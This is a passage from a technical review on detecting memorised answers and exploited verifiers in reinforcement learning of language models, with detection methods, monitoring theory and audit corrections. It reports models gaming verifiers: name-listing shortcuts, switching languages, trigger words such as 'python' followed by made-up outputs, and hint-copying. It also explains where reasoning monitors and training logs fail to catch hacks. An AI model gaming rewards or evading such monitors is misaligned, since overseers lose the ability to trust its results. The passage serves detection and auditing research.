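Choosing the best checkpoint tends to overstate performance, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually above the true level. In the program-verification run mentioned earlier, held-out reward peaked at 0.581 at step 430 and ended at 0.539. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes the gap between the training and held-out curves as consistent with overfitting. But evaluation took place every five steps, so the peak was the highest of at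 least 86 readings, and part of the later fall could be a return to the true level. The same bias inflates late gains when researchers report the best checkpoint after saturation, as the definition of the residual gain requires.

### When holdout accuracy rises without learning

A holdout set is useful only if the model has not seen it. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models scored zero on the same test with a benchmark published after Qwen2.5.

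Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy on problems whose answers the model already remembers by making it more likely to use those answers. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 300 of 500 holdout problems and can solve none of the others, but only 60 percent of its responses reach a readable final answer, so it scores 36 percent. If training on unrelated problems teaches it to always reach a readable final answer, it scores 60 percent without having learned any mathematics. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies how rewards unrelated to correct reasoning can activate memorised answers in contaminated models.

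Wu and colleagues found this pattern when they rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose, but on newly generated arithmetic problems random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, while correct rewards improved accuracy. Part of the MATH-500 gain came from the model adjusting to the chat template, since the untrained model scored much better without it.

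Contamination can therefore hide memorisation of the training set, because the holdout curve rises even if the policy has only memorised answers. It also complicates the comparison between Qwen and Llama. If Qwen has memorised some of MATH-500 and Llama has not, that may partly explain Llama's smaller gain. This makes the results on SCP-Hard and on program-generated puzzles more important. Qwen also gained more on SCP-Hard, but that set has only 50 problems, and neither model consistently did better on the puzzles.

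### When the inference holds

Full training reward with flat holdout accuracy is evidence of memorisation if the holdout is clean, resembles the training problems and is large enough to show the expected improvement. Nearly all responses must finish within the length limit, and the starting accuracy must leave room to rise. Training the same starting model on more problems should raise accuracy on that holdout. An audit should also find that the accepted training responses are correct, because otherwise an exploited verifier would explain the reward equally well.

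These conditions make a failure to generalise likely, but the policy may have learned a method that works only for a narrow class of problems, without storing answers. Showing that it memorised answers requires evidence from individual training problems, such as correct answers that the reasoning does not support, or high reward on wrong labels that no common mistake would produce. Tests on altered or shortened prompts can then confirm memorisation.

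Llama's run on eight mathematics problems comes close to showing memorisation. More training problems improved its results, the model readily fitted wrong labels in a related run, and its reasoning often failed to support correct answers. This evidence applies only after step 55, since held-out accuracy rose before then. Jin and colleagues' comparison supports the weaker conclusion that extra updates raised reward on the training problems more than accuracy on new ones. Without tests on individual training problems, we cannot tell whether the policy stored answers or became better at a narrower range of mathematics.

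## How can stored answers and exploited verifiers be detected?

Stored answers and exploited verifiers need different tests. A stored answer is correct, so regrading it won't expose the problem, and the test has to change the question. An exploited verifier accepts wrong responses, which a different check can catch on the same questions.

### New numbers and new names

The most direct test for a stored answer is to change a training problem so that the same method works but the old answer is wrong. For example, a policy that can add 4,817 and 2,366 should also be able to add 5,942 and 1,608. Renaming the people or objects in a word problem is a weaker test, because the correct answer stays the same and the remaining wording may be enough to trigger recall.

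A drop in accuracy after changing a problem's numbers isn't enough to show that the policy memorised the answer, because the new numbers can make the problem harder (8,001, unlike 8,000, doesn't divide evenly by 16). The test therefore needs control problems from the same source that the policy never trained on. Suppose changing the numbers lowers accuracy from 95 to 70 percent on trained problems and from 72 to 68 percent on the controls. About 4 points of the 25-point drop then come from harder numbers, and the other 21 suggest that the policy relied on having seen the original problems.

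If the policy answers 5,942 + 1,608 with 7,183, the answer to the original sum, it has almost certainly recalled that answer, because an arithmetic slip would rarely produce the same number. A policy that has learned a formula for one narrow type of problem will pass with any numbers, so passing rules out a stored answer but not a narrow skill.

Wu and colleagues tested models on newly generated problems. Their program builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from the integers 0 to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those integers, with 1,000 problems of each length. When prompted with their chat template, the Qwen2.5 models became gradually less accurate as the expressions got longer, as one would expect if they were calculating the answers. But these problems test only arithmetic, so a good score doesn't show whether a model has stored the answers to competition problems.

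### Completing a shortened prompt

The partial-prompt test gives a model only the beginning of a problem and checks whether it reproduces the rest. This test showed that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500. The table shows the percentage of problems that two models completed word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, 80% shown | 60% shown |
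|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

When shown 80 percent of a problem's text, both models could complete some problems even from the newest benchmarks, probably because many problems end in a standard request that is easy to guess. Showing a shorter opening better distinguishes recall from guessing.

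A second score counts how often the continuation contains the correct answer. When shown 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the answer in 53.6 percent of cases and Llama in 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench the figures were 2.0 and 1.0 percent. A model can get the answer by luck here too, as Llama did on one AIME 2025 problem, where it reached the right answer from a partial prompt through faulty reasoning.

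The completion test is best at detecting text that the model saw before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of responses, not of prompts, so a policy could store an answer at this stage without learning to recite the question. Comparing how often the starting model and the trained policy find the answer from partial prompts would show whether recall had increased during training.

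### Why random rewards can raise scores

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, as described earlier, and Wu and colleagues found that rewarding the model's most common wrong answers also raised it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

They attribute the gain from random rewards partly to clipping. When rewards are random, a token's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative, so without clipping its updates would cancel on average. Clipping blocks only the updates that would move the token's probability ratio further out of range, so the remaining updates lower the ratio when it is above 1.2 and raise it when it is below 0.8.

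For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward pushes roughly balance. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. The probability can fall below 0.68 but can't exceed 1, so only the upward push operates. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce tokens that are already likely, including those in memorised answers when the benchmark is contaminated. The same process has little effect on 10-step arithmetic, where Wu and colleagues put typical token probabilities near 0.5.

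This explanation applies only when there are several updates per batch, since clipping has no effect with only one. It also cannot explain all of the gain on MATH-500, because part of that gain came from adapting to the chat template.

Wu and colleagues compared responses before and after training using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. Identical texts score 1. After training with random rewards, the score was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on new arithmetic problems. The higher overlap on MATH-500 fits the idea that training mainly brought out existing responses, although a model might also change less on familiar kinds of problems that it had never memorised.

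Training on the new arithmetic problems gave a clearer contrast between correct and incorrect rewards. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually scored higher than the best of 16 samples from the starting model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on 5-step problems that largely disappeared on 10-step ones, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. Because the answers had many decimal places, Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers, so both the problems and the reward scheme differed from those used for MATH-500.

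A training run with random rewards can test a benchmark. If scores rise nearly as much as they do with correct rewards, gains on the benchmark are poor evidence that the policy has learned to reason, whether they come from recall or formatting.

### Traces of recall inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for the same recall in the internal activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. It first measures perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. Over 150 steps of training Qwen with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, both perplexities rose. The study interprets the opposite movements in Qwen as a shortcut from the prompt to a remembered answer.

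To locate the shortcut, the study copied activations from the trained model into the starting model, one layer at a time, and measured how much accuracy this restored. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20. The study then reset parts of these layers to the starting model's weights. On problems it classed as leaked, accuracy fell from 98 to 86 percent on MATH-500 and from 88 to 72 percent on Minerva Math. Accuracy on problems it classed as stable hardly changed. Resetting layers 21 and 22 instead caused smaller drops, of 6 and 10 points.

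These findings led to a test for individual prompts. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, scores each prompt at layer 19. If the score is higher than those of 99 percent of control prompts, the test halves the activity of 50 selected neurons while the model answers. If the answer then becomes wrong, it probably depended on the shortcut. Among 128 MATH-500 problems that the model got right only after training, the probe flagged 79, and weakening the neurons made 19 answers wrong. The probe flagged none of 130 problems from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

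The evidence has several weaknesses. All 128 answers were correct before the intervention, so any disturbance could only lower the score. The study also counts a problem as leaked if training changed the model's answer from wrong to right, but better formatting can also cause that change. Minerva Math is a particular concern because Qwen completed only 0.4 percent of its problems when given the first 60 percent of each one. Either the partial-prompt test misses this contamination, or layers 18 to 20 do more than retrieve remembered answers.

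The layer numbers may not apply to other models either. A smaller analysis of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using 38 leaked problems, found a similar pattern, but the study limits its claim to that model family.

### Responses that converge

Engineers know which prompts they trained on, but outsiders usually don't, and an outside evaluator may want to know whether a company used benchmark problems in reinforcement learning. Older tests for exposure look for text to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. They work less well here because reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to reproduce a given text.

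Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, look instead at how similar a model's responses to the same prompt are. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B and counted three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred across its responses. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training prompts and from 840 to 3,476 on other prompts. Responses became more similar on both sets, but more so on the training prompts.

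Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, uses this difference in four steps:

1. Sample 32 responses to the prompt.
2. Compute the edit distance between every pair, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one response into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.
3. For each response, keep only the distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. Average the 10 smallest of these distances, and flag the prompt if the average is low.

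Nearest-neighbour distances matter because responses often settle into a few groups instead of one. Suppose four responses form two pairs, with distances of 0.10 and 0.20 within the pairs and about 0.65 between them. The average over all six distances is about 0.48, so the responses look varied. But the nearest-neighbour distances are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, and the two smallest average 0.10.

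Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen training prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-training prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. They tested four publicly released models and four that they trained themselves on logic puzzles.

| Method | Public models | Models trained for the test | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-kNN Distance | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
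| Perplexity of the response | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Recall (effect of an unrelated prefix on probability) | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Self-Critique (similarity of entropy patterns) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| CDD (distance of samples from the most likely response) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The results for the public models may be too favourable. The training prompts came from each model's own training set, while most of the comparison prompts came from hard competition benchmarks. A model tends to give more varied responses to problems it can't solve, so the detector may have partly measured difficulty. The models trained for the test allow a fairer comparison, because both groups contained puzzles of the same kind. Min-kNN Distance still did clearly better than the other methods on these models, but its results ranged from 0.80 down to 0.57, which is close to chance.

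A detector with an AUC of 0.70 is too inaccurate to judge individual prompts. If the scores of clean prompts and training prompts followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean prompts would catch only about 29 percent of training prompts. In a benchmark of 1,000 problems of which 100 had leaked, it would flag about 119 problems, and only 29 of them would be leaked. Whole benchmarks are easier to judge because, under the same assumptions, the average scores of 100 leaked problems and 100 comparable clean ones would differ by about five standard errors.

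Rewording the prompts lowered the detection AUC only slightly on one public model, from 0.72 to 0.71. In a separate test of a model trained on both mathematics and code, the AUC was 0.80 for mathematics but 0.69 for code, perhaps because programs allow more varied solutions. The method needs no token probabilities but took 6.65 seconds per prompt, compared with 2.22 for Self-Critique.

Even a perfect score would show only that the model had trained on a prompt. A policy that has learned a reliable method may also write nearly the same solution every time, so convergence doesn't distinguish a stored answer from a learned method.

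### Asking for a different solution

Low entropy alone is a poor sign that a model has trained on a problem, because entropy falls on unfamiliar prompts as well. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, therefore propose Self-Critique, which compares entropy across two responses. The method records the entropy at each token of the model's most likely response, then shows the model that response, prompts it for a different solution and records the entropies again. The more similar the two entropy sequences are, the more likely it is that the model trained on the problem.

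The score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. The shorter sequence is padded with zeros before the similarity is calculated. For example, the invented sequences (0.1, 1.0, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7) have a similarity of 0.995. If two responses had 400 and 500 tokens, their similarity would be multiplied by 0.8.

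The comparison depends on position. Shifting the first sequence by one place, to (1.0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1), lowers its similarity to the second from 0.995 to 0.28, even though the values don't change. A second response that repeated the old reasoning after one extra opening word could therefore look new.

Tao and colleagues added half the problems from two AIME benchmarks, and some puzzles from two logic datasets, to the reinforcement learning data. Their detection method, Self-Critique, had an average AUC of 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing method. The AIME results are uncertain because each benchmark has only 30 problems. With 15 added and 15 held back, the 95 percent interval around an AUC of 0.72 runs from about 0.54 to 0.90.

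Self-Critique did less well when Zhang and colleagues tested it. They used the same two starting models and the same procedure for adding logic puzzles to the training data, but got AUCs between 0.43 and 0.54, compared with the 0.63 to 0.67 that Tao and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, which may have hurt the method, since two truncated responses have the same length and their length ratio carries no information. On a different model, they measured an AUC of 0.75 for mathematics, so the method can work, but its accuracy depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

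Contamination from pretraining also makes detection harder. When Tao and colleagues added half of the GSM8K test set, school mathematics problems known to have leaked into pretraining data, Self-Critique worked better on the problems with weaker signs of pretraining exposure. Zhang and colleagues found the same for Min-kNN Distance. Both detectors are therefore least reliable on old, widely copied benchmarks, where contamination is most likely.

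### Renaming the trains

Detecting an exploited verifier requires a second check that the same trick can't pass. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a check, called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, for tasks in which a model has to infer a logical rule from examples.

In a simple version of the task, train0 has a red car and travels east, while train1 has a blue car and travels west. The model has to write a rule that explains the directions. A good answer is that a train travels east if it has a red car. The model can instead list the labels, stating that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. The ordinary verifier checks only whether the answer gives each train the right direction, so it accepts both answers.

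The second check renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and their cars become c1 and c2. The rule about red cars still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it mentions only the old names, train0 and train1. An answer that passes the original check but fails after renaming counts as a shortcut. The test doesn't require a new answer from the model or access to its weights or reasoning.

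Some shortcuts were harder to spot by eye. In one case, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a rule, but it classified a train as eastbound if the train had any of the cars it listed by name. Renaming the cars exposes this shortcut too.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks. For GPT-5-mini, they varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Tasks solved with a valid rule (%) | Shortcuts | Tokens used (millions) |
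|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Medium | 68 | 32 | 4.9 |
| High | 80 | 84 | 13.1 |

(For high effort, the paper's separate counts by difficulty add up to 83.) More effort produced more shortcuts but also far more valid rules, so most of the extra successes were genuine. Shortcuts were concentrated in difficult tasks. In the hardest quarter of tasks, GPT-5-mini at high effort solved 44 percent with a valid rule and used shortcuts on another 24 percent, so its accuracy under the ordinary verifier would have been 68 percent.

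Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since they found none in the other models. The comparison supports this only weakly, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-5, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, took 13 shortcuts. It had more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, which took none.

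A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming check. In the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two checks gave similar rewards until about step 250. After that, the ordinary reward kept rising while the reward under renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. Training with the flawed verifier was therefore enough to produce the shortcut.

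All of these results come from one benchmark about trains. The test also catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that happened to fit the examples by combining colours, lengths and loads would still pass after renaming, so detecting it would require new trains. Similarly, renaming the variables in the faulty leap-year function would not reveal its error, but testing it on the year 1900 would.

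### Verifier errors that follow a pattern

A verifier's error rate, measured before training, is a reasonably good guide to the danger it poses if the errors are random and not too frequent, since such errors mostly slow learning down. It is less reliable for systematic errors, which depend on what a response contains. The policy can learn to trigger these errors, so the error rate changes during training.

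In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an otherwise exact verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers. Accuracy started at about 20 percent and reached 90 percent with the exact verifier.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delayed, then nearly normal |
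| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Plateau below normal |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau below normal |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse to near zero |

Verifiers that wrongly rejected correct answers did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid the rejections. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

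Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. When the verifier accepted close answers, it was accepting nearly every response by about step 50. The responses within almost every group then received equal rewards, so learning stopped. The two trigger words led to different results because the policy learned the kind of response that usually followed each word. "Certainly" tended to precede ordinary, mostly correct working, whereas after "python" the policy wrote code that nobody ran and then made up its output.

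Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the pattern, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that response $i$ would have under an exact verifier. In a group of four with two correct responses, each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. $C(t)$ is then −1 if the pattern appears only in the two wrong responses, and 0 if it appears in one correct and one wrong response. In tests with many three-word triggers, patterns that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive.

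A verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the policy's final accuracy. In one experiment, a verifier that accepted close answers only on one side of the true value made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides. Training with it nevertheless led to lower accuracy, probably because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Verifiers therefore need to be checked repeatedly during training, using the policy's current responses. Counting common phrases in those responses could also reveal a trigger phrase that is spreading, though harmless stylistic habits would show up too.

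Using an exact verifier once every 10 steps largely removed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. These experiments used planted errors and simple sums, whereas a real verifier may have several flaws that interact.

### Reasoning effort and internal probes

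Some exploits leave no sign in the written reasoning. A model might get the answer from a problem's ID number, then write an ordinary-looking solution that ends in that answer. A monitor that reads the solution could easily miss this. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) instead measures how much of the reasoning the model needs before it can earn the reward.

TRACE cuts off a model's reasoning at several points, has it answer immediately and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning kept. Suppose a model that doesn't use a shortcut earns average rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of its reasoning. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.46. A model that uses a shortcut might earn 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives an area of 0.96.

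The paper compares TRACE with monitors, which are language models that read the reasoning and look for cheating. The comparison uses F1, a score that combines the share of hacks a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. TRACE improved on the strongest 72-billion-parameter monitor by over 65 percent in mathematics and on a 32-billion-parameter monitor by over 30 percent in programming.

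A stored answer should also give a high TRACE score, because the policy can produce it with little or no reasoning, and an easy problem can give one too. Running the test on the starting model as well would help identify problems that were easy from the outset, since they should score high in both models. A large rise during training could still mean that the policy had stored the answer, found an exploit or learned to solve the problem quickly.

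Internal probes could in principle catch an exploit while the model is still writing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tunes one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of both. This network breaks the activations down into a small number of active features, which a classifier uses to estimate, token by token, whether a response is a hack.

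A classifier trained this way might learn to recognise the fine-tuned model instead of the hacking. To rule this out, it would have to distinguish hacked from honest responses by the same model. The fine-tuned model also learned its hacks from supervised examples, and a policy that discovers an exploit through reinforcement learning may represent it differently. When a program can compute the right answer, checking the response directly is simpler than reading activations, so probes are more useful when the right answer is hard to establish.

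### Choosing a test

The tests differ in the access they require as well as in what they detect.

| Test | What it needs | What it catches | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Answers that can be recomputed, and untrained control problems | Stored answers | Flags problems that became harder; misses formulas that fit only one type of problem |
| Renamed objects in a problem | Reworded problems with the same answer | Dependence on exact wording | Misses recall that survives rewording |
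| Partial prompts | The original text, and a newer benchmark for comparison | Stored answers, mainly from before reinforcement learning | Counts guessable endings and lucky answers; can miss answers stored later |
| Training with random rewards | A second training run | Benchmark gains that don't depend on correct rewards | Doesn't separate recall from better formatting |
| Min-kNN Distance | 32 responses per prompt and comparable clean prompts | Prompts used in reinforcement learning, whether or not the answer is stored | Flags easy or well-practised problems; weak on single prompts |
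| Self-Critique | Two responses and their token probabilities | The same | Sensitive to small shifts in wording; near chance in one independent comparison |
| Isomorphic Perturbation Testing | A task with arbitrary names and a verifier that can run the renamed version | Exploited verifiers, where the trick depends on names | Misses rules that fit the examples by accident |
| Reasoning effort (TRACE) | Control over where reasoning stops, and the verifier | Exploited verifiers, and probably stored answers | Flags easy problems |
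| Internal probes | Model weights and labelled examples | Either form, depending on the labels | May learn features of one model or data set; can fail on new exploits |

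## Can training logs alone expose the problem, and how should a run be monitored?

Training logs can show that a run has become unstable or stopped learning, but not whether the responses the verifier accepts are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can determine this from the policy and the verifier's rewards alone. Engineers therefore need independent checks of correctness, and the logs mainly help them decide when to run those checks.

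### When reward rises while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues sort responses into three groups: correct, accepted but wrong, and rejected. If $p$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the share of correct responses is $p_G = p(1-q)$. With dots for rates of change,

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

Correctness falls whenever $p\,\dot q$ is larger than $(1-q)\,\dot p$. Suppose the verifier accepts 70 percent of responses ($p = 0.7$), 30 percent of those are wrong ($q = 0.3$), and a training step raises $p$ by 1 percentage point and $q$ by 2. The rise in $p$ adds 0.7 points of correctness and the rise in $q$ removes 1.4, so correctness falls by 0.7 points while reward rises by 1.

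Whether $q$ grows depends partly on the starting mix. In the simplest case, where a prompt has one response of each kind and each response has its own logit, the accepted response that starts out more likely becomes more likely still relative to the other. The paper also simulates a task in which responses share parameters. When half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness fell throughout training. When 30 percent were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 10 percent were wrong, it kept rising. Acceptance rose in all three cases. One clean check early in a run isn't enough, because correctness can fall later, as it did in the 30 percent case.

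### Why the logs can look identical

In the earlier leap-year example, suppose the prompt doesn't say which years or which calendar matter. Program A checks only whether the year divides by four, and program B also applies the modern exception for century years. Both pass the tests on 2020, 2023 and 2024, and both are correct if the task concerns only the years 1901 to 2099. If the task includes 1900, A is wrong under the modern calendar, while B is wrong under the Julian calendar, where every fourth year is a leap year.

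Three training runs, one for each of these intentions, would produce identical logs if they had the same starting weights and random seeds. If the runs match up to some step, they have the same policy and sample the same response. The verifier gives that response the same reward in each run because its three tests don't depend on the intention. The update is therefore the same, so the runs still match after the next step. The entropy and KL curves are also identical, because entropy depends only on the policy, and KL only on the policy and the reference.

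Moya and colleagues draw three conclusions from this argument:

- A monitor can't tell the run in which both programs are correct from a run in which one is wrong. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate.
- Knowing that one program is wrong doesn't help, because the logs fit either choice. Whatever a monitor says about program A, it is wrong under one of the two calendars.
- No training correction based on the logs can guarantee fewer wrong responses without losing correct ones. An update that makes A rarer and B more common helps under one calendar and does harm under the other.

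The last conclusion also applies to a KL penalty. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the penalty keeps KL below $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the initial acceptance rate. The share of accepted but wrong responses can differ from the reference's by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With $p_0 = 0.3$ and β = 0.04, the first bound allows up to 17.5 nats per response, but the second reaches 1 at 2 nats and no longer limits the change beyond that. Going from 10 percent to perfect accuracy takes at least 2.3 nats, so a KL limit tight enough to make the second bound useful would prevent that improvement.

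### How much the assumptions matter

The proof assumes a fixed verifier. If engineers add a test for the year 1900 during the run, the test adds new information about the task and exposes every stored response that fails it. The proof then covers only the errors that both versions of the verifier accept.

It also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Dropping this assumption doesn't help a monitor, because it only adds to the possibilities that fit the logs. Total correctness then includes correct responses that the verifier rejects, so it can fall even as accepted errors become rarer, if these rejected responses disappear faster.

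The most important assumption is that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the verifier's output. Logs usually include the text of the responses, so anyone who knows the task and the rule for century years can see what is wrong with program A. The proof also doesn't cover tests with new numbers or renamed objects, because each adds a fact about the task, such as that a valid rule doesn't depend on names.

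The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible truth, but a heuristic can still work on a particular kind of task. To find out whether it does, engineers need past runs in which somebody checked the responses. Suppose an alarm went off in 60 percent of past runs with an exploited verifier and in 20 percent of the others. If one run in ten has the problem, an alarm raises its probability from 10 to 25 percent, which may justify an audit but is too low to conclude that the verifier has been exploited.

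In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a model had to name the features that explained why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. One verifier rewarded any list of features sufficient to settle the decision, so the heuristic of naming nearly everything earned a high score. Reward from this verifier ended at 0.940, while the exact score for the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to an average of 0.871.

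The number of features per explanation rose to about eight, in cases where three determined the decision. The researchers had predicted this increase, so they knew to count features. The explanations' word counts stayed normal, so von Csefalvay's recommendation to investigate any change of more than 30 percent in mean response length would probably have missed this exploit.

### What a holdout can add

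If the training verifier also grades the holdout, the holdout curve shows how often the verifier accepts answers to new problems. The curve can still reveal stored answers, because an answer stored for one prompt is useless on another. The impossibility result doesn't apply to stored answers, because they are correct. The holdout can also reveal exploits tied to particular training problems, such as memorised outputs for hidden tests.

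An exploit that works on any prompt raises reward on both training and held-out prompts. Moya and colleagues built such a case with Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right final pair, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses to unseen test prompts, up from 69.5 percent, but only 2.2 percent were correct, down from 30.5 percent.

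Using a different grader for the holdout closes part of this gap. For programming, engineers can reserve tests that training never uses. They can also use a slower, stricter check, because a holdout of 500 problems needs far fewer evaluations than training does.

### Training on audit results

Audits can correct a run as well as diagnose it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the acceptance rate and $h$ the gradient of the share of accepted but wrong responses. The simplest correction, raw audit correction, subtracts a multiple of $h$ from each update. Because the same weights produce all responses, the subtraction may also make correct responses less likely.

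Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient for correct responses is (3, −1), and the gradient for wrong but accepted responses is (3, 1). Their sum $g$ is (6, 0). A small step in the direction −h = (−3, −1) lowers the share of wrong responses in proportion to 10, but it also lowers the share of correct ones in proportion to 8.

Projected audit correction first removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$:

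$$h_\perp = h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

In the example, $h_\perp$ is (3, 1) − (18/36)(6, 0) = (0, 1). A step along (0, −1) lowers the share of wrong responses by one unit and raises the share of correct ones by one unit, so acceptance is unchanged to first order. Ordinary training raises the share of wrong responses by $g \cdot h = 18$ units. Because $h_\perp$ has length 1, each unit of weight on the correction lowers that share by one unit, so the weight must exceed 18 before wrong responses become rarer.

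The theorem behind this method requires audits to cover every wrong response the policy might produce and the verifier would accept. In practice, auditors can check a random fraction of accepted responses and scale up what they find. If they check a quarter, each wrong response they find counts four times. The estimate is right on average but noisier than one from a full audit.

Moya and colleagues tested both corrections on the digit task. The table gives results on unseen prompts, averaged over five runs.

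| Training | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) | Accepted but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Raw correction, all accepted responses audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Projected correction, all audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Raw correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

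After training, acceptance differs by less than one percentage point across the five methods, while correctness ranges from 2.2 to 98.4 percent. Projection made no difference to the final result, but it helped early on. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts at round 5 was 85.0 percent with projection and 65.6 percent without it. With projection, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses instead of all of them reduced audits per run from about 293 to 72.

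These results show that a modest number of correctness labels can reverse a severe exploit under favourable conditions. The task had one planted exploit, and a program supplied perfect labels. Anyone with such a program could use it as the verifier instead. The method would be most useful when audits are accurate but expensive, though the total cost then grows quickly with the size of the run. With 4,096 rollouts per round and 80 percent acceptance, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses means about 820 audits per round.

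### How many responses to audit

Detecting a problem takes far fewer audits than correcting it. If a share $w$ of accepted responses is wrong, $n$ random audits miss all the wrong ones with probability $(1-w)^n$. To find at least one with 95 percent probability,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-w)}$$

For $w = 0.05$ this gives 58.4, so 59 audits are enough.

| Accepted responses that are wrong | Audits needed |
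|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

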